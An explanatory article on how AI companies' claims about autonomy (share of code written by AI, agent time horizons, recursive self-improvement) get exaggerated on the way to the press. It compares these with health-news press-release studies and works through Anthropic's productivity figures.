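# Exaggerated claims of AI autonomy in company announcements and the press

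## What an autonomy claim says, and when it is exaggerated

An autonomy claim is a statement about how much of a task an AI system did, or can do, without human direction or help. AI companies make these claims in blog posts, technical reports and interviews. Many of the best-known claims concern the companies' own work, such as how much of their code AI writes, how long a job an AI agent (a model that uses software tools over many steps) can finish, and how much the current model contributes to the next one. Journalists repeat the claims to a public that has few ways to check them. Some claims are exaggerated, meaning that they go further than the evidence the company had at the time. Others hold up, including a few that would have sounded absurd a year earlier.

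In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development. It defined "leading" as being able to complete most of a given task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt", with people still supervising. *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, covered the announcement and the wider subject. Its headline continued, "Leading labs say the scenario is near." Lower down, the reporters wrote that the models were not yet working completely autonomously and that Anthropic had not expressly said how close it was to that point. They also reported that developers describe the technology as approaching self-improvement, so the headline had some basis. But anyone who read only the headline would come away with the idea of machines improving themselves,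 when the company had reported a percentage of supervised work.

### Four meanings

Claude's 26% is a share of the work, so it depends on what the company counts. Anthropic's essay "When AI builds itself" says Claude had written or co-written 80% of the company's code by May 2026. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, repeats that figure. The 80% and 26% figures are four months apart. They don't contradict each other, because writing code is a smaller job than carrying a research task from a prompt to a result.

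Other claims concern the length of task a system can finish alone. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern" able to do "tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days". It defined the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, so people still choose the tasks.

An autonomy claim can also be about how many decisions humans still made, such as picking the problem, writing the test of success, throwing away bad attempts and deciding when to stop. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, said in March 2026 that "humans are gradually getting less and less in the loop" on improving them. That claim is about human decisions, but it doesn't include a number.

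Finally, a company may claim that a system improves its own successor, as OpenAI did when it said in its announcement of GPT-5.3-Codex that the coding model had helped create itself. A system can do very well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, an agent that works from a detailed specification may write all of a program's code while making almost none of the decisions.

### Recursive self-improvement

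The claim that AI can build its own successors has the longest history, and its terms are the most loosely used. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means an AI system designing and building a better successor, which then does the same, without people driving the process. The idea goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British mathematician I. J. Good. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he concluded that an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* reproduces the passage.

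Good's argument starts from a machine that already outperforms everyone at everything, so it doesn't help us assess the models in the present debate, which write good code on request. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that a kind of recursive self-improvement (RSI) has been going on for years, since developers use each generation of models to write code for the next. The AP reporters found that some companies apply the term to any contribution by AI to model improvement, while others reserve it for AI that works towards that goal fully autonomously. On the loose definition, the claim is true but not very interesting, since the definition would nearly cover a compiler that compiles its own next version. OpenAI's statement that it sees "early signs" of RSI in today's systems could mean almost anything between these two definitions.

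People who accept the strict definition still disagree about how close AI is to meeting it. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, argues that progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research, because AI works much faster than people. Matthew Barnett, co-founder of the company Mechanize, points to "data and compute bottlenecks". If experiments are held up by a shortage of chips rather than of researchers, faster researchers help less. Measuring the share of code AI writes or counting the tasks it finishes doesn't settle this disagreement.

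### How capable agents are in late 2026

The standard yardstick for task length comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its researchers introduced the measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), and they explain the current method in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR hires skilled professionals and times them on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks are well-specified, which means that the goal and the test of success are fixed in advance. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, or an estimate where METR lacks good timings. The agent then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve for its chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*:

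p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b ln t))

Here *a* reflects the agent's strength, and *b* reflects how fast its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is e^(a/b), the task length at which the curve crosses one half. The 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 4^(1/b).

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's report of 20 November, estimates that these horizons double about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. The longest was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation. The pace has quickened. In January, METR (2026) calculated a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023.

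A 27-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the agent works alone. METR's researchers explicitly reject the second reading, and agents typically finish several times faster than people when they succeed. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human comparison is with someone new to the project, such as a freelancer on the first day, who needs longer than someone who knows it well.

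News stories tend to lose these details. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described the chart as showing AI "getting twice as good" about every seven months. The chart shows the length of tasks doubling, and length doesn't convert evenly into difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps. The individual horizons are also rough. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human timings through METR's analysis. Doubling times moved by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If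 the same factor applied to the November figure, 27 hours could be anything from about 12 hours, which is still more than a working day, to about 62.

Agents do worse on tasks that can't be scored automatically. METR asked models to design new evaluations for its own research, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. But models are improving on such tasks too. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on the design task, while a year earlier METR had rated every model clearly below the bar.

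The research group Epoch AI tested six models, including the two strongest on its own capabilities index, on real office tasks from its own staff. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none met Epoch's standard for an employee. The investor Ramez Naam used figures that OpenAI and Google had published about use inside the companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that extrapolations from METR's chart overstate the length of task that models complete at 80% success by 33 times at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. These ratios are probably too precise, because the comparison uses Epoch's index rather than METR's direct measurements and, as Naam acknowledges, some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. But the conclusion that the extrapolations are too high agrees with Epoch's result and with METR's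 earlier finding that agents do worse on messier tasks.

When a company announces in late 2026 that its agent finished a programming job of a day or more, and a test confirms it, the claim is unremarkable. A claim that an agent did a researcher's job, including making the choices, needs a different kind of evidence, which time horizons cannot provide.

### When a claim is exaggerated

A claim is exaggerated if it is stronger than the evidence its maker had at the time, whether or not it later comes true. Suppose a company's records show that engineers stepped in during four of ten trial runs, and its chief executive announces that the agent works unaided. The announcement is an exaggeration, even if the next model needs no help six months later. A claim is understated if it is weaker than the evidence its maker had.

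A forecaster exaggerates only by professing more confidence than the evidence allows, so a forecast can fail without being exaggerated. Good also wrote in 1965 that it was "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would be built within the twentieth century. Boys Who Cried AI, a website that tracks old predictions, rightly lists this one as incorrect, but Good was offering a probability rather than reporting a result.

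Later events can mislead even about whether a forecast failed. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range of roughly 15 to 40. Seven weeks later METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the January forecasts much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is close to the original guess, although METR had changed its tasks in between, so the comparison is rough. The forecast looks better in December than it did in March, even though the evidence behind it in January has not changed.

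Vague statements are harder to judge, because nobody can say what would make them false. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, describe AI terms such as "agent" and "reasoning" that have both a narrow technical sense and a broad everyday one. They use "glosslighting" for the practice of benefiting from the broad sense while being able to retreat to the narrow one when challenged. Glosslighting doesn't require an intention to deceive, only that the misleading impression was foreseeable. The phrase "early signs of recursive self-improvement" fits this description well. Such a statement can be tested only once its maker picks a definition, so a critic who refutes the strongest reading hasn't shown that the maker exaggerated.

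Some true claims sound incredible. In early 2025, METR estimated that AI time horizons were doubling roughly every seven months. At that rate, a one-hour horizon would grow to about seven hours in twenty months. A forecast of 27 hours would have sounded like a sales pitch, even though it turned out to be right.

### From the record to the reader

A claim about AI autonomy usually begins in internal records, such as test logs, code histories and staff surveys, which outsiders rarely see. When METR examined Anthropic's evidence for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Staff then write a technical document, such as a system card (the technical and safety document a company publishes with a model), which has room for definitions and caveats. Next, the company announces the claim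 to the public in a blog post, report, social media post or executive statement. A reporter writes a news story about the announcement, an editor adds a headline, and readers form a belief from the result.

Some claims skip a stage, and others go through one several times. METR's figure of up to 27 hours is a little over three eight-hour days, but the trade publication The Information reported it as tasks that take a person about a work week. Faisal took the work week from there, and the headline became "AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work", followed by a clause on AI's failures of judgment. By then the 50% success rate had been dropped, but Faisal's story kept the limit on judgment and METR's warning that most of the human times in the new set are estimates.

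Transformer's *Against the METR graph* found that people who repost METR's chart often imply, or state outright, that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. In its own explanation of the measure, METR rejects the inference that an eight-hour horizon means all jobs can be automated. The claim changed somewhere between the measurement and the repost, but comparing only those two cannot show who changed it.

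## What studies of health news found about press releases

To find out where a claim becomes exaggerated, researchers need to compare three texts about the same result: the technical account, the announcement and the news story. Health researchers have done this for hundreds of studies, partly because health news affects which medicines people take. The texts are also easy to find, since universities post their press releases online and most releases about research are based on a published article. The health researchers' results are the best available evidence on how claims change before they reach the public, although they concern health rather than AI.

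### The 2014 study of British universities

For *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues collected all 462 press releases about published health-related research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011. They matched each release to its journal article and to any stories in the national press, 668 in total. Roughly half the releases led to no stories, while some led to as many as ten. Coders graded how strongly each text put its claims. A second coder repeated about a quarter of the work, and the two agreed 91% of the time.

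The researchers counted a press release or news story as exaggerated if it went further than the journal article did. They didn't try to judge whether the article itself was right.

They looked for exaggeration in advice, claims about causes and claims about relevance to humans. They graded advice on four levels: none, implicit advice, explicit advice to people other than the public (such as doctors), and explicit advice to readers. For causes, they looked at studies that had found only a correlation, say between drinking wine and getting cancer. Some other habit of wine drinkers might explain such a correlation, so the study can't show that wine causes cancer. Coders placed each text's main statement on a seven-point scale, on which "linked to" ranks below "might increase", which ranks below "increases". For relevance to humans, they looked at studies of animals, cells or simulations and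 checked whether the release or the story presented the result as one about people.

Of the releases where advice was relevant, 40% gave stronger or more direct advice than the article. Of those about correlations, 33% made a stronger causal claim than the article, and of those about animals, cells or simulations, 36% went further in applying the findings to humans.

The news stories followed the same pattern. When a release contained exaggerated advice, 58% of the stories about it did too. When the release stayed within the article, 17% of the stories still went beyond it. Sumner and colleagues summarised the gap as an odds ratio, which is the odds of an outcome in one group divided by the odds in another. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

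odds after an exaggerated release = 0.58 / 0.42 ≈ 1.38

odds after any other release = 0.17 / 0.83 ≈ 0.205

odds ratio = 1.38 / 0.205 ≈ 6.7

The published ratio is 6.5. The printed percentages are rounded, and the researchers estimated the ratio with a statistical model that accounts for several stories coming from one release.

News stories exaggerated causal claims 81% of the time when the press release did and 18% of the time when it did not, an odds ratio of 20. For animal research the rates were 86% and 10%, an odds ratio of 56. Odds ratios are easy to misread as "times more likely". A story was about three times as likely to contain exaggerated advice if the release did, and about nine times as likely to exaggerate an animal result. The odds ratio of 56 is also very uncertain (95% confidence interval 15 to 211), because only 48 of the releases about animals, cells or simulations led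 to any news.

Journalists added some exaggeration themselves. Multiplying the rates by the number of stories in each group gives about 100 stories with exaggerated advice that followed an exaggerated release, and about 30 that followed a release without it. For causal claims, the numbers are roughly 75 and 30. So roughly a quarter of the exaggeration that reached readers was not already in the release.

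### Repeating the study

The same group then applied its method to press releases issued by journals. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016), in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, coded 534 releases from the *Lancet*, the *BMJ*, *Science*, *Nature* and four other Nature journals. Exaggeration was less common than in the university releases, but it was again associated with exaggeration in the news. The researchers point out that authors tend to be less involved in journal releases than in university ones, which doesn't fit scientists' common belief that authors tone releases down.

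In *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (2019), Bratton, Adams and colleagues sampled 348 releases from the original 20 universities, covering the first halves of 2014 and 2015. This time two people coded every set. The study is a close repeat but not an independent one, because several members of the first team took part.

| Study | Type of claim | Releases exaggerated | News exaggerated, after an exaggerated release | News exaggerated, after any other release | Odds ratio |
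|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumner and colleagues, university releases, 2011 | Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% | 6.5 |
| | Causes | 33% | 81% | 18% | 20 |
| | Animals to humans | 36% | 86% | 10% | 56 |
| Sumner and colleagues, journal releases, 2011 | Advice | 23% | 46% | 25% | 2.4 |
| | Causes | 21% | 80% | 26% | 11 |
| Bratton and colleagues, university releases, 2014–15 | Advice | 51% | 49% | 60% | 0.7 |
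| | Causes | 27% | 82% | 16% | 24 |
| | Animals to humans | 21% | 72% | 9% | 27 |

The results for causal claims are consistent across studies, but the result for advice disappeared in the replication, where stories were, if anything, slightly more likely to exaggerate when the release had not. Bratton and colleagues suspect that their definition of exaggerated advice is the reason. If a study links chocolate to a lower risk of disease, a sensible reporter may add a warning not to eat too much of it, and the coding scheme would count that warning as exaggerated because the journal article didn't contain it. That seems right to me, because such a broad definition would count some good journalism as exaggeration.

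Policy changes are a likelier explanation for the drop in animal-to-human exaggeration, from 36% of releases to 21%. Universities used to avoid mentioning their animal laboratories, but many backed a declaration on openness about animal research at the end of 2012. From May 2014, during the second sampling period, most signed a fuller agreement that covered media releases. Bratton and colleagues think this probably accounts for the drop.

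### Whether exaggeration wins coverage

Press officers might exaggerate because they expect more coverage. In the 2011 university sample, 59% of releases with exaggerated advice led to at least one story, against 52% of the rest. For causal claims the figures were 57% and 50%, and for animal research 50% and 43%. None of these differences was statistically significant. Bratton and colleagues also found no significant difference, and concluded that exaggeration appears not to increase coverage.

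In all six comparisons in the two university studies, exaggerated releases got more coverage, by between 1 and 12 percentage points, and the confidence intervals leave room for gains of 20 points or more. In the Netherlands, Schat and colleagues coded 129 university releases and 185 stories from 2015 for *Overdreven gezondheidsnieuws* (2018) ("Exaggerated health news"). They found that exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to get coverage, with an interval of 1.02 to 2.04. Among journal releases, those with exaggerated advice got less coverage than the rest, while those with exaggerated causal claims got more. Exaggerating quite possibly brings a small gain in coverage, but a large one looks unlikely, at least for universities.

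### Exaggeration inside the paper

Comparing press releases and news stories with the journal article misses any exaggeration in the article itself. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* (Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues, 2012) checked the abstracts and press releases of 70 randomised trials for "spin", meaning reporting that plays up a treatment's benefit, for example by stressing a subgroup that improved when the trial's main outcome did not. Spin appeared in the conclusions of 40% of the abstracts and in 47% of the releases. The release had spin in 26 of the 28 cases where the abstract did, and in 7 of the other 42.

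The researchers also had a news story for 41 of the trials. Spin appeared in 17 of the abstracts for those trials, 19 of the releases and 21 of the stories, so neither press officers nor journalists added much. Judging spin is harder than ranking verbs, and the two reviewers agreed only moderately well. Assessors who read the full articles rated the treatment as beneficial in 54% of trials, compared with 79% for those who read only the releases.

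Exaggeration in press releases is hard to blame on press offices. For *Press Releases by Academic Medical Centers* (2009), Woloshin, Schwartz and colleagues interviewed the media offices of 20 American medical centres. All 20 asked the scientists to approve releases, and only two routinely brought in an independent reviewer. Coders judged that 29% of a sample of 200 releases exaggerated the importance of the work, as did 26% of the releases' quotations from the scientists.

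### What a release leaves out

A claim can also mislead because it leaves out a number or a caveat. A drug that halves a risk sounds impressive until the reader learns that the absolute risk fell from two in a thousand to one in a thousand. Schwartz, Woloshin and colleagues (2012), in *Influence of medical journal press releases on the quality of associated newspaper coverage*, checked whether 343 newspaper stories about 100 articles from five major medical journals reported absolute risks, harms and limitations.

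When the press release gave absolute risks, 53% of news stories did too, compared with 9% when the release omitted them and 20% when the journal had issued no release. The shares of stories that mentioned harms were 68%, 24% and 36% respectively, and the shares that mentioned the study's limitations were 48%, 16% and 21%. These gaps remained after the researchers accounted for whether the journal abstract contained the information.

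The figures suggest that a poor release is worse than none, perhaps because a reporter who has a release is less likely to read the journal article. The evidence for this is weak. Most of the differences between poor releases and no release were not significant, and 25 of the 32 journal articles without a release came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which doesn't issue them, so the comparison is largely between that journal and four others.

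In their 2016 paper, Sumner and colleagues pooled their university and journal press releases and found that only 14% of releases about correlations carried a caveat on the causal claim. News stories included a caveat 46% of the time when the release had one and 10% of the time when it didn't. Releases with these caveats were also somewhat more likely to get coverage (63% against 47%), though press offices may take more care over studies they expect to make the news.

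### What the studies cannot show about cause

Researchers in these studies did not randomly assign which releases were exaggerated, so the link between exaggeration in releases and in news stories could have other causes. An ambiguous discussion section in a paper might lead the press officer and the reporter to make the same overstatement independently. A scientist who oversells a finding to the press office may oversell it again in an interview. Reporters may also have worked from a second release, since journals and universities sometimes both issue one.

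Copying is still the best explanation for most of it. Schwartz and colleagues compared the numbers in the stories with those in the press releases and abstracts. Of the stories that quantified results, 26% used a number found in the release but not the abstract, and 7% used one found in the abstract but not the release. Reporters could have found some of the numbers missing from the abstract in the full article, but probably not most of them.

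The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. Despite the gap between 81% and 18%, correcting every release might not cut exaggerated causal claims in the news to 18%, because some reporters would use the stronger wording anyway. Measuring the effect requires an experiment that changes real releases before reporters see them, which researchers have since tried.

The finding on coverage has the opposite weakness. If press officers exaggerate mainly when a result is dull, exaggeration could be winning those results more coverage without the comparison showing it. Bratton and colleagues describe one experiment that avoids this problem. Trainee journalists chose among releases that differed only in how strong the causal claim was and whether there was a caveat, and neither seemed to affect their choices.

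### From universities to AI companies

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to compare the strength of claims in AI companies' announcements with that in their own technical papers. The closest is *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), which compares 424 of OpenAI's web articles with 180 of its publications. It counts words such as "safety", "risk" and "ethics", which isn't enough to tell whether a web article claims more than the paper behind it. In *AnthroScore* (2024), news headlines describe AI in more human terms than research abstracts do, but the comparison doesn't include company announcements.

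Some of the health findings should carry over to AI, since a reporter working from a press release on deadline is in much the same position in either field. The AI reporter may depend on the announcement even more, because there is often little else to read. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, found that coverage in three leading US newspapers was more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools.

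The grading method would carry over too. Causal claims gave steady results because the wording falls into a natural order, and autonomy claims can be ordered in a similar way:

- AI suggested work that people then redid.
- AI did the task while people checked each stage.
- AI did the task from a single instruction and people checked the result.
- AI did the task and nobody checked.
- AI also chose the task.

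Anthropic's definition of "leading" belongs near the middle of this list, because under it people still supervise. A story about machines that improve themselves belongs at the bottom, with the strongest claims. A coder could record that difference without judging how good Claude is.

It is harder to decide what to compare an AI company's announcement with. A university release usually has a peer-reviewed article behind it. A company's announcement may have a system card, which the company also wrote and which no journal has reviewed. Peer review does catch exaggeration. The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, an American funder, reviews the final reports of the projects it pays for. *Peer review reduces spin in PCORI research reports* covers 64 of them. Reviewers or editors found spin in 55, and the authors addressed the comments in 47 of those. If a system card already overstates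 what the AI can do, an announcement that matches it would count as accurate, just as the releases Yavchitz and colleagues studied matched their abstracts.

Some announcements have no technical document to compare them with. When the Cardiff researchers graded causal claims, they could not make a comparison if a text contained no statement about the relationship. The same rule would exclude AI claims like Musk's remark that humans are "less and less in the loop", which may have no written source to check against. The sample would then lose the claims with the least evidence, and the measured rate of exaggeration would be too low.

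Papers by outside academics would be a poor substitute. *Frontier Lag* (2026) audited 12,668 papers that evaluate AI and found that the median paper tested a system well behind the best available at the time. The gap was 1.3 times the difference in capability between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was widening every year. More than half of the abstracts nevertheless drew conclusions about AI in general. An accurate company claim could therefore look exaggerated next to these papers because the academics had tested an older model. Papers at the main AI conferences can also overstate their own results. In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) paired more than 10,000 claims from two of those conferences with evidence from the same papers to score how far the claims go beyond the results.

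A better approach, and the right one for autonomy claims too, is to compare the claim with the evidence offered for it. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) does this for 17 published claims that a compressed model, one shrunk to run more cheaply, performs as well as the original. The claims come from method papers, official model pages and vendors' documents. The audit does not call any of them false, and several are very probably correct, but a correct claim can still lack support in the tests its maker reported.

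It requires access to the evidence, though, and outsiders often don't have it. Even METR's assessment of Anthropic came out heavily redacted.

An AI company that announces its own results is both researcher and press office. Universities are similar in some ways, since their scientists approve their own releases and all 20 of the centres that Woloshin and colleagues interviewed counted media coverage as a measure of success. Drug companies are a closer match to AI companies. *Quality of Pharmaceutical Industry Press Releases Based on Original Research* points out that they use releases to address shareholders as well as doctors and reporters, usually without an editorial process to confirm the results. Yet Yavchitz and colleagues found spin in 45% of releases about trials with commercial funding and 49% of the others. Their sample is small, and every trial in it had passed a journal's peer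 review. This suggests that the lack of peer review may matter more than the profit motive.

The finding on coverage is the least likely to apply to AI companies. Roughly half of the university releases got no story, so press officers were competing to be covered at all. A new model from a leading AI company will be in the news whatever the announcement contains, so the question is what the stories claim.

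Eagle and Sherry (2026), in *Discordance in causal terminology between scientific papers and subsequent press releases*, adapted the Cardiff scale into a scored word list and applied it to 61 releases about a brain disease found in people with repeated head injuries. Causal words such as "causes" or "prevents" scored two points, tentative ones such as "linked" scored one, and "associated" scored zero. By this measure, 39 of the 61 releases used stronger language than the papers' abstracts. The method is crude because it gives "increases" two points even in a sentence denying that anything increases. A first study of AI announcements could use a similar word list to keep it inexpensive, but this flaw would matter a lot. "Not yet fully autonomous" contains the same key word as "fully autonomous", so human coders would still have to read the sentences.

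## From share of code to self-improvement: one company's figures followed through

Anthropic is a good company for comparing claims with evidence. Since 2025, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given figures for how much of the company's code AI writes. The company has published some of its measurements, and METR has examined others from the inside. The claims also build on one another. If Claude writes most of the code, each engineer should produce more of it, researchers with more code should get more research done, and the models should then improve faster. On one plausible set of assumptions, the gains shrink along the way, so that 8 times as much code means about 2.8 times as much research per person, and research that moves about 1.8 times as fast overall.

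### The 90% forecast

In a March 2025 interview, Amodei said he thought AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing "essentially all of the code" within twelve. He said programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the main design decisions. This was a bold forecast at the time. According to Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code (code accepted into the shared codebase) before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

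By September 2025 Amodei was saying that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. In October he told Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all Anthropic's code. Amodei replied that this was true on many teams, but "not uniformly".

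Soon afterwards, the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research examined these remarks in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, which estimates that AI wrote around 90% of merged code on a minority of teams and about 50% across the company. If all useful code were counted, including scripts run once and thrown away, the share would have been closer to 90%. Redwood had no official figure, so it based its estimates on Amodei's statements and private conversations with Anthropic staff.

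Even without Redwood's estimate, "absolutely true" was an exaggeration. Amodei's own range a month earlier started at 70%, and he narrowed the claim as soon as Benioff repeated it. Redwood allowed that anyone who followed the whole exchange could have got roughly the right idea. But journalists used Amodei's first statement, which he didn't clearly retract.

The forecast itself has held up better. Redwood's analysis put the date for reaching 90% at roughly 9 to 15 months after the interview, between December 2025 and June 2026. In May 2026, 14 months after the interview, Anthropic measured the share at more than 80%. Amodei was wrong about the timing, probably by most of a year, but he was right that the share would soon rise from the low single digits to most of the code.

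Redwood also doubted that the share of code written by AI means much. AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of low-value code, so a company could reach 90% while its engineers worked less than twice as fast as before.

### What Anthropic counted

In a footnote to the June 2026 essay, Anthropic explains why its leaders had publicly said "90% or more" when its measured figure was "more than 80%". The leaders were counting scripts and experimental code, but the measured figure covers only lines merged to production. Redwood had drawn the same distinction the previous autumn.

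The 80% figure is probably an understatement. Anthropic calls it conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's lines and the remainder includes code that other software generated automatically. In the same essay, Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If people had written 20% of that by hand, they would have written 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 times as much by hand as they did before AI, which is hard to believe. If they wrote no more than they used to, Claude's share was at least 1 − 1/8, or 87.5%.

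Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, puts output per person in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.5 times the old level. By the same calculation, Claude would have written at least 60% of the code, a little above Redwood's estimate for October. The share could have been 90%, but only if engineers were writing a quarter as much by hand as before.

Anthropic gives two baselines for the figure of 8. It compares 2026 with 2024 in the body of the essay, but with the whole period from 2021 to 2025 in the summary at the top. Both can't be exactly right, because Anthropic also reports that output per engineer stayed flat through 2024 and climbed during 2025. If 2025 averaged 1.5 times the old level, the five-year average would be 1.1 times that level and the multiple would be about 7.3. The difference is small, but people copy the summary, and Tom's Hardware repeated its dates. Kwa gives the baseline as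 2021 to 2024. He also points out that the figure is total code divided by the number of contributors, so it doesn't describe the median engineer, and a few very prolific people could pull it up.

The essay's pull quotes omit a more important caveat from its body. In the body, Anthropic writes that there "isn't full consensus" among staff about the quality of Claude's code, but that many believe it was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good. The highlighted version drops both the lack of consensus and the "many believe", and presents parity as a fact. It also changes "better within the year" to "strictly better". Both versions appear in the same document, so no press officer or reporter was involved in the change.

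Anthropic is otherwise fairly careful. It warns that lines of code measure quantity over quality, and that 8 is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". The largest multiple in the essay is 52. In an internal test in April 2026, Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's strongest model, sped up a small model's training code by that factor. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a factor of 4 on the same test. In a footnote, Anthropic cautions against reading the 52 as a real-world training speed-up, because the result depends on how inefficient the starting code was.

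To estimate productivity itself, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated producing about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI at all. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, not those they took on because AI made them easier. Anthropic wrote that the true figure was probably somewhat lower, partly because of METR's evidence that developers overestimate how much AI helps them, but still called the overall claim plausible. METR (2026) had found an earlier Anthropic staff survey to be weak evidence, citing its sample size and framing among other problems.

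Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains what the claim means if read literally. Anthropic would have to value its AI tools as much as having staff who, without AI, worked four times as fast at everything, including coding, meetings and thinking. In April 2026, Redwood thought this was very unlikely.

### From code to research

How many times more a person produces with AI than without it is called researcher uplift. Eight times the code can't mean eight times the research, because researchers also read, think, write and wait for experiments. In July 2026 Kwa worked out what it could mean, using the Cobb-Douglas function, economists' simplest model of something that takes more than one input to produce:

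Y = q_c^β × q_o^(1−β)

Here Y is research output, q_c is the amount of code, q_o is the amount of everything else, and β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. Suppose that AI multiplies the code by M and does nothing for the other work. Then q_o cancels when the new output is divided by the old, which leaves

uplift = M^β

Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, so 8 times the code gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. If half of the new code is padding, the real increase is 4 times and the uplift is 4^0.5 = 2.

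The uplift depends heavily on the two inputs, and outsiders know neither well. Kwa's 50% is roughly the median of the values people told him they found reasonable. The table shows the uplift for other values.

| Real increase in code | Coding was 30% of the job | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 1.9 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 4 times | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 2.5 times | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 |

There are good reasons to think the real increase is below 8. In a trial METR ran in early 2025, ten developers did some tasks with AI and some without, and they added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it. Dividing 8 by 1.8, roughly the middle of that range, gives about 4.4. People also use AI to write things they would not have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of all the dependencies between a project's tasks, and a complete redo of a project's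 statistics for one sanity check. Some people may also simply enjoy using AI.

Kwa doubts that verbosity explains much more than a factor of two. Output per person rose from 2.5 to 5.8 to 8 times the old level over three quarters, and AI was already writing most of the code when that rise began, so a change of style can't account for most of it. Nate Rush, a colleague, thought Kwa had concluded too much from one metric. Rush argued that if AI's code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times. That gives the 1.6 in the middle of the table's bottom row.

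The model also assumes how easily other work can replace code, and Kwa tested that assumption with a more general function. If code is nearly useless without more of everything else, researchers will move away from coding, and code output can rise 8 times only if AI has made coding more than 20 times faster. If extra code can easily replace other work, researchers will spend most of their time coding, and the same rise requires AI to have made coding only about 5 times faster. The uplift is between 2.75 and 2.91 in both cases. This is partly luck, because the main correction to M^β is proportional to −ln M + (ln M)²/2, which is zero at M = e² ≈ 7.4, close to 8. But even if the real increase in code is 4 times, the same change in assumptions moves the uplift by only about 7% in either direction. The uplift therefore depends mostly on how much of the code is useful and how much of the job was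 coding before AI.

Kwa gets 2.3 to 2.7 after allowing for AI to speed up routine code more than important code. The 2.8 figure rises to 3.2 if AI also makes the non-coding half of the job 1.3 times faster. His own estimate is about 2.5 from coding agents alone.

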